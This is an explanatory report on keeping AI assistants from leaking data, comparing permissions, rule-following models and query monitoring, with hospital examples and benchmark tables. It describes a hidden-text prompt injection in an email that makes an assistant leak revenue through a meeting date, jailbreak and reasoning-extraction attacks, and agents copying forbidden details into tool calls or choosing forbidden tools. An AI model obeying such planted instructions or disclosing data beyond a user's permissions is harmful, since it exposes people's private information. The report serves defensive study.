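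Noise is unacceptable in an answer about a drug dose, and a system can't easily add it to the text of a document. The hospital could instead give exact answers and keep track of what each user has learned from them. For salaries, it might refuse any average whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than five people. This blocks the question about the nine colleagues, but comparing groups two at a time isn't enough. In a department of 20, a manager could ask for the averages of all 20, of ten of them, and of nine others. Every pair of groups differs by at least ten people, yet the manager can multiply each average by its group's size and subtract the two smaller totals from the largest to get the remaining person's salary. The system has to check all the earlier answers together, which takes more computation as the history grows.

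Two managers with separate budgets can also combine their answers if one asks about the ten people and the other about the nine. A shared budget for the whole role prevents this, but then one busy analyst can use it up for everyone.

### Limits on volume and coverage

A query limit is easy to understand and enforce, but it does little against attackers with many accounts. At ten requests per account per day, collecting 16 million exchanges in 60 days takes about 27,000 accounts. The three companies in Anthropic's February report already had about 24,000. A clinician who asks 20 questions a day would reach the same limit halfway through a shift.

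Limiting how many different records a user can reach suits the hospital better than limiting the number of queries. Suppose a clinician asks 40 questions about 8 patients, and a thief asks one question about each of 40 patients. Both send 40 queries, but a limit of 25 patients a day stops only the thief.

A thief who looks up only 20 patients a day could still collect up to 5,000 records in 250 working days. The hospital therefore also needs a monthly limit, based on how many different patients people in each role normally see.

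Some legitimate jobs require access to a wide range of records. An infection-control nurse tracing an outbreak may need hundreds of records in a day, and an auditor may need a sample from every ward. The hospital could raise their limits for a named task and a fixed period, but someone has to approve the increase. Tracing an outbreak is too urgent to wait for approval, so the nurse should get answers immediately and have the queries reviewed afterward, as emergency staff do.

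Model providers have a similar problem with customers who process large amounts of data. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, says that in most distillation, which it describes as fairly harmless, developers use a model to process and refine data they already have. A company that sends millions of similar requests to clean up its own records can look much like one that is copying the model. Volume alone can't distinguish the two, so a strict limit on it would drive away some of the provider's largest customers.

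### Linking accounts

Linking accounts can reveal a campaign even when every question is ordinary. This is fairly simple at the hospital, because each account belongs to a known employee. A provider has to infer who is behind each account, and honest organisations share many features with proxy networks. For example, a hospital's accounts may all share a payment method and network address. Its staff send similar questions and become active together when a shift starts.

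The provider therefore needs to know which organisation a group of accounts belongs to. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. When it detects signs of abuse, such as someone reselling access, it can ask users to verify their identity and bans accounts that don't. An honest user who can't complete the check loses access. Proxy services also use login keys stolen from real companies, so blocking an account may interrupt the victim's work.

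According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation and shares signs of attacks with other providers. Sharing these signs helps against attackers who split their requests between companies, but one company's mistake could then spread to the others.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news article, reports that Anthropic sometimes bans linked accounts less than two hours after an operation begins. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced a drop of 90% to 99% in the data that distillers collect. That drop is the combined effect of several defences, including classifiers and restrictions on the model's reasoning, so it doesn't show how much linking accounts contributes.

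The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a false positive rate of less than 0.1% for these defences. If that rate is per request, a customer who sends 100,000 requests a day could have up to 100 wrongly blocked. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since September 2026 to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest customers may also have to pay for some wrongly blocked requests.

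### Making answers less useful to copy

A provider can also limit what each answer reveals, which works even if nobody identifies the attacker. A model's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable for training another model, so Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

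Attackers often edit the earlier part of a conversation to make the model reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that developers using the company's newest models can no longer make such edits and still keep the reasoning. Some legitimate programs also edit conversations, to shorten them or to change the tools available to the model, and developers may have to rewrite these programs. Until they do, they can have the system discard the affected reasoning, but the model may then produce many more tokens, which cost money. Developers who run long, complicated tasks will probably notice this most. People who use Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

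## Would enforcing permissions on the data, or training the model to refuse, work better?

Enforcing permissions on the data is the most reliable way to stop people from getting information outside their role, because a model can't reveal data it never receives. Models given forbidden data and rules for protecting it still leak some of it, often even after special training. But permissions don't stop a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account if the account is allowed to access the data, so an organisation worried about these threats also needs to monitor queries.

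### Keeping forbidden data from the model

If the hospital's software checks a clinician's permissions before each search, the clinician can't get the hospital's income out of the model, however they word the question. This check needs no threshold or stored questions, so it works from the first day of a new role and doesn't flag a clinician who asks about a rare disease. If the permissions cover individual patients, it also distinguishes a doctor's request for Mrs Larsen's record from a request for her neighbour's, which embeddings can't do.

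Checking only the asker's permissions isn't always enough. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. He adds an instruction in invisible text to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. It finds the revenue, $7 million, and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the reply, which tells Bob the figure. A record of normal queries wouldn't help, because "Draft a reply to Bob" is a normal query. A filter on the answers would probably let the date through too.

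Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose that the software give the model only material that everyone in the exchange may see. Bob can't open the revenue file, so the assistant either leaves it out or asks Alice for consent. If the assistant sends emails without showing them to Alice first, it always leaves the file out. The rule makes some ordinary tasks harder. A clinician who wants help with a letter to another hospital would have to approve the use of each internal document, or write those parts without the assistant.

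### Permissions for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for example on an organisation's own documents. The model may then reveal or paraphrase those documents without retrieving anything, so checking permissions at retrieval no longer protects them. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let people use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. This guarantees that the model can't reveal anything from those documents that its users couldn't already read.

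The cost is that a model for many people can learn from only a few documents. Suppose the hospital's documents divide up like this:

| Users of the model | People | Documents they may all read | People × documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 470 | 1,000 | 470,000 |
| Clinicians | 400 | 6,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Accountants | 50 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| Human-resources managers | 20 | 1,500 | 30,000 |

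If an administrator names the users, Microsoft's method selects every document that all of them may read. Otherwise, it takes each distinct access list, finds all the documents that everyone on the list may read, and adds any other people who may read all of those documents. It then picks the combination with the largest product in the last column. In this example, it picks the clinicians' model, which accountants couldn't use. If only a patient's care team may read that patient's record, even the clinicians' model would have to be trained without patient records.

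Permissions also change. Retrieval software can look up the current permissions for every question, but a trained model keeps what it has learned. If a clinician loses access to one training document, the hospital has to withdraw the clinician's access to the model or train a new model without the document. Bhatt and colleagues leave access lists that change or contain errors to future work. When someone from outside the organisation joins an exchange, there may be no fine-tuned model that everyone is allowed to use, and the system has to fall back on a general one.

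Microsoft uses an early version of the method in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own documents. Microsoft's *Copilot Tuning overview* states that tuned agents return only information that the user is allowed to see. Microsoft limited the public preview to organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences, so few have been able to try it. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reproduces a notice to customers, Microsoft is temporarily withdrawing the tuning option for several kinds of agent, but existing tuned agents will keep working.

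### Documents with mixed contents

*ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) objects that many documents contain both permitted and forbidden information. Its example is a file with job descriptions that anyone may read and performance reports that only each employee's manager may read. If the software withholds the whole file, people lose the job descriptions, but if it provides the file, a manager can get reports on other managers' staff. *Contextual Candour* (2026) similarly argues that checks at retrieval can't control what a model does with mixed material once it is in the prompt.

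The hospital could split such files into sections and give each section its own permissions. This takes work, and Fazlija and colleagues point out that a model might still infer a secret from several harmless sections. They propose supplementing ordinary access controls with a model that knows the rules and decides what to reveal, but this works only if the model applies the rules reliably.

### Giving the model the rules

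To test this, Fazlija and colleagues used census data to invent a company with 45,233 employees. Each prompt contained a question about one employee, the records of that employee and five others, and the access rules. Users were allowed to see all their own data, but someone else's only if they worked in human resources or supervised that person. The model had to give either the exact answer or a fixed refusal.

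The researchers asked seven models 10,500 questions each. Some of the questions came from users who falsely claimed to be somebody else:

| Model | All questions correct | Permitted questions | Forbidden questions | False claims of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 80.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 83.9% | 57.6% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 64.6% | 94.6% | 34.5% | 13.6% |
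| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.8% | 97.5% | 24.1% | 45.3% |
| Phi-4 | 59.4% | 84.3% | 34.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.0% | 57.3% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1% | 48.1% | 10.1% | 3.7% |

The overall score is the average of the scores for permitted and forbidden questions, so a model that refused everything would get 50%. Two of the seven models scored lower. Llama 3.3 answered nearly every permitted question but also most of the forbidden ones, so it seems to have largely ignored the rules. GPT-4o mini's failures were mostly invented or badly formatted answers, so it leaked less than its low score suggests.

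The rules were simple and the data was in neat rows, so an ordinary database could have enforced the rules without mistakes. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that models that fail here will probably do worse with real documents.

Klisura and colleagues ran a similar test on questions that a model has to turn into SQL. They took 153 databases from a collection called Spider and 80 from a harder one called BIRD, and gave each database four roles. The first role could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns of each table, and the fourth very little. The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model both checks the permissions and writes the SQL. In the second, one model writes the SQL and another checks it. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned a model on permitted and forbidden examples from Spider. These are the F1 scores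 for refusals, without worked examples in the prompts:

| Model | Spider: one model | Spider: separate checker | Spider: fine-tuned | BIRD: one model | BIRD: separate checker | BIRD: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | – | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 0.88 | – | 0.76 | 0.85 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

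The separate checker helped every model. Fine-tuning gave the best score on Spider but transferred poorly to BIRD, so a model trained on one hospital's databases might need retraining for another's. Even with a checker, GPT-4o mini let through about 5% of the forbidden questions on BIRD, and about 22% of its refusals were wrong. Every design did worse with long policies. With a checker, F1 fell from 0.90 for short policies to 0.69 for long ones.

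Klisura and colleagues marked the answers with an ordinary program, and a database can run the same permission check on any SQL that a model writes. The hospital could therefore let the model write the query, then run it under the user's own role so that the database enforces the permissions.

### Training models to respect permissions

In an early attempt, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024, *SUDOLM*) trained three Llama models to answer medical questions only when the prompt included a secret key of ten random tokens. The models' F1 scores were above 0.99, and in a small test they refused every prompt with a wrong key. The design has only two access levels, and anyone who learns the key can access everything it protects.

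Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 30,897 correct answers from the 2025 test. They then tested these and other models on a new invented company:

| Model | All questions correct | Permitted questions | Forbidden questions | False claims of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 96.0% | 14.5% | 0.9% |
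| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 97.3% | 56.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 98.8% | 21.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 73.7% | 97.3% | 50.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 74.7% | 98.8% | 50.6% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 63.3% | 97.2% | 29.4% | 0.8% |

Training nearly quadrupled the smaller model's score on forbidden questions, but the model still failed on 43% of them and lost 9.3 percentage points on a general reasoning test. False claims of identity remained the hardest category, although the hospital has a simple solution outside the model, which is to identify the user from the login.

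The same paper proves a limit that applies to permissions as well. It measures an attacker's advantage over random guessing:

advantage = (chance of a correct guess − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G)

G is the number of possible answers. The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for certainty. Suppose there are five salary bands (G = 5), and someone who knows only a colleague's job title can guess the band correctly 70% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time, so the advantage is (0.7 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.63. No rule about salaries can reduce this advantage while job titles remain visible.

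Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, got much better results by making the model write out the permission check before it answers. The prompt labels the user, and where relevant the documents and tools, with permissions. The model first states which permission the request needs, then which permissions the user has, and finally whether they match. The training examples include users with the right permission, the wrong one and none.

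Li and colleagues tested three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) on five datasets, which covered knowledge inside the model, retrieved documents and tool use. The models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. In a separate test with eight kinds of jailbreak, attacks on the two larger models succeeded at most 0.27% of the time, but up to 9.1% of attacks on the smallest model succeeded when users had no permissions. When users had permission, accuracy ranged from slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning to 10 percentage points lower.

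Li and colleagues also gave SudoLM's method users who had a permission, but the wrong one. Even without a jailbreak, these users got forbidden answers 79% to 100% of the time. (The comparison is a little unfair, since SudoLM was designed for two levels.)

Another experiment inserted a false step into the written check, such as a statement that a valid permission didn't match. Refusals of permitted requests rose from 0% to 100%. The written check therefore controls the answer, so a wrong label can produce a wrong decision. If every document already has a correct label, ordinary software can compare the labels before retrieval and make no mistakes. The method seems most useful for knowledge already inside the model, where there is no document to withhold.

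### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these tests are small or old. Newer ones follow disclosure rules better on some tests, but not consistently. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) measures how well models follow higher-priority instructions when other instructions conflict with them. On controlling disclosure, GPT 5.4 scored 95.5 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.0, but Grok 4.20 scored 68.5. On respecting limits on which capabilities they could use, Opus 4.6 scored 81.6 and GPT 5.4 scored 100.

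*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) tested limits on how much detail a model may reveal from its prompt. Two AI judges marked the answers and often disagreed about how many broke the limits:

| Model | Violations, first judge | Violations, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.3% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5 | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% | 15.2% |
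| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.5% | 12.2% |

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o, but Sonnet 5 did not clearly improve on Sonnet 4.6. The much older Llama did about as well as any of them. At these rates, a hospital that relied on the model alone would have a violation in roughly one of every ten answers where a violation was possible.

Agents can also leak data through the tools they use. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), agents copied forbidden personal details into requests to other programs in 60 of 120 sessions. The sessions with leaks exposed an average of 3.25 of the four protected details. Stricter written policies reduced leaks from the DeepSeek models but not consistently from the Claude models.

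*EAIR* (2026) tested what happens when one agent passes a task to another without passing on the user's permissions. The second agent could ask what the user was allowed to see. In 90 runs with ten models, agents that asked did so only after reading the protected data, and none used the reply to limit what they disclosed. *EAIR* deliberately used a vulnerable setup, so the results show that this failure is possible, not how often it happens in companies.

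Hiding what a model isn't allowed to use works better than training it to refuse. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool in 96% of tasks where the prompt claimed a higher role and nothing restricted the tools. When a separate program hid the forbidden tools from the models, they never chose one. No published test of this kind seems to cover the strongest models available in December 2026.

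### Misuse by people with permission

Permissions protect data only if people set them correctly. Managers may give a whole department access to a folder because one person needs it, or forget to remove access when somebody changes jobs. An assistant makes such mistakes more dangerous, because users no longer have to know that a file exists or where it is. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that Microsoft Copilot customers had found the assistant could let them read human-resources documents and chief executives' emails. A record of allowable queries could flag a clinician's question about salaries even if someone has mistakenly opened the salary file to everyone.

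Permissions can also be too narrow for emergencies, so many hospitals let doctors override them by giving a reason. *Mitigating Privilege Misuse in Access Control through Anomaly Detection* (Hasel Mehri, Wester and colleagues, 2023) studied a month of records from a Dutch hospital. About a third of the hospital's 1,522 doctors used the override, 15,572 times in total. A dishonest doctor or a thief with a doctor's password could also use the override.

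Hasel Mehri and colleagues looked for misuse among requests that the access system had already approved. They took the 425,404 requests granted to doctors and described each by seven features, such as the department, the computer's location, whether it was day or night, and how many requests the doctor had made that hour. Software sorted the requests into seven patterns. Each doctor's profile consisted of every pattern that the doctor had shown at least once, and the system flagged any new request that fitted a pattern outside the profile. (Two patterns belonged to a pair of "doctors" who made nearly 2,000 requests a week and turned out to be automated programs.)

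The researchers built the profiles from 95% of the granted requests and tested them on the other 5%. The system flagged only 6 of these 21,266 requests, or 0.03%. It also caught 72% of the simulated misuse, but the rate depended heavily on the kind:

| Simulated misuse | Requests | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| More requests than usual | 5,991 | 75% |
| Night requests by someone who works days | 317 | 100% |
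| Weekend requests by someone who works weekdays | 241 | 100% |
| Requests on an unusual weekday | 78 | 0% |
| Requests from an unusual place | 465 | 17% |

The average of the five rates is only 58%, because the first kind made up most of the test. The system missed a quarter of these requests because a data thief's requests look normal each day until their total gets too high. It missed every request on an unusual weekday because its features distinguished only working days from weekends and holidays.

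The false positive rate is much lower than those of the role classifiers for SQL. In a hospital group with 100,000 requests a day, it would mean about 28 false alarms. If 10 of the requests were attacks and the system caught seven, about one alarm in five would be real. But the test requests came from the same month as the profiles, so the rate could rise as people's work changed. The profiles were also lenient, since a single past request was enough to add a pattern. Almost every doctor's profile included the most common pattern, which mainly covers daytime requests on working days, so a thief who took a few records during office hours would probably go undetected.

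When the researchers ran the system on the emergency overrides, it flagged 23, of which 19 happened at night. Nobody knows whether any of them were misuse. The system couldn't evaluate another 16 because the doctors who made them had no ordinary requests to build a profile from.

The profiles covered the circumstances of a request but not which patient it concerned or what the doctor wanted to know. A record of questions to an assistant could also include what each question was about.

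### The three approaches compared

| | Permissions on the data | A model that applies the rules | Monitoring of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outsider with a stolen password** | Limit the thief to what the account may see | Has the same effect, less reliably | May catch unusual hours, volumes or subjects |
| **Insider asking outside the role** | Stop the leak if they are set correctly | Refuses anywhere from almost none to nearly all forbidden requests, depending on the model and its training | Catches some, though ControlNet was only 67% to 72% accurate |
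| **Insider misusing data within the role** | No protection | No protection | May catch large thefts but misses small ones |
| **Harvesting of the model's capabilities** | No protection, because the attacker may use the model | Little protection, because each request looks permitted | Can work if the provider compares accounts |
| **Needed in advance** | Correct permissions for every document or section | The same permissions in the prompt, and often training examples | Past queries for each role, mostly free of attacks |
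| **Typical failure** | A setting that is too broad exposes data without any warning | The model leaks data or wrongly refuses, and rewording can change the result | Attacks that look normal pass, and unusual work causes false alarms |

A hospital can use monitoring to improve its permissions. If in the past year no accountant has asked about a patient's treatment, accountants probably don't need access to treatment records. Once a manager confirms this, the hospital can remove the permission so that a thief with an accountant's password can't reach those records.
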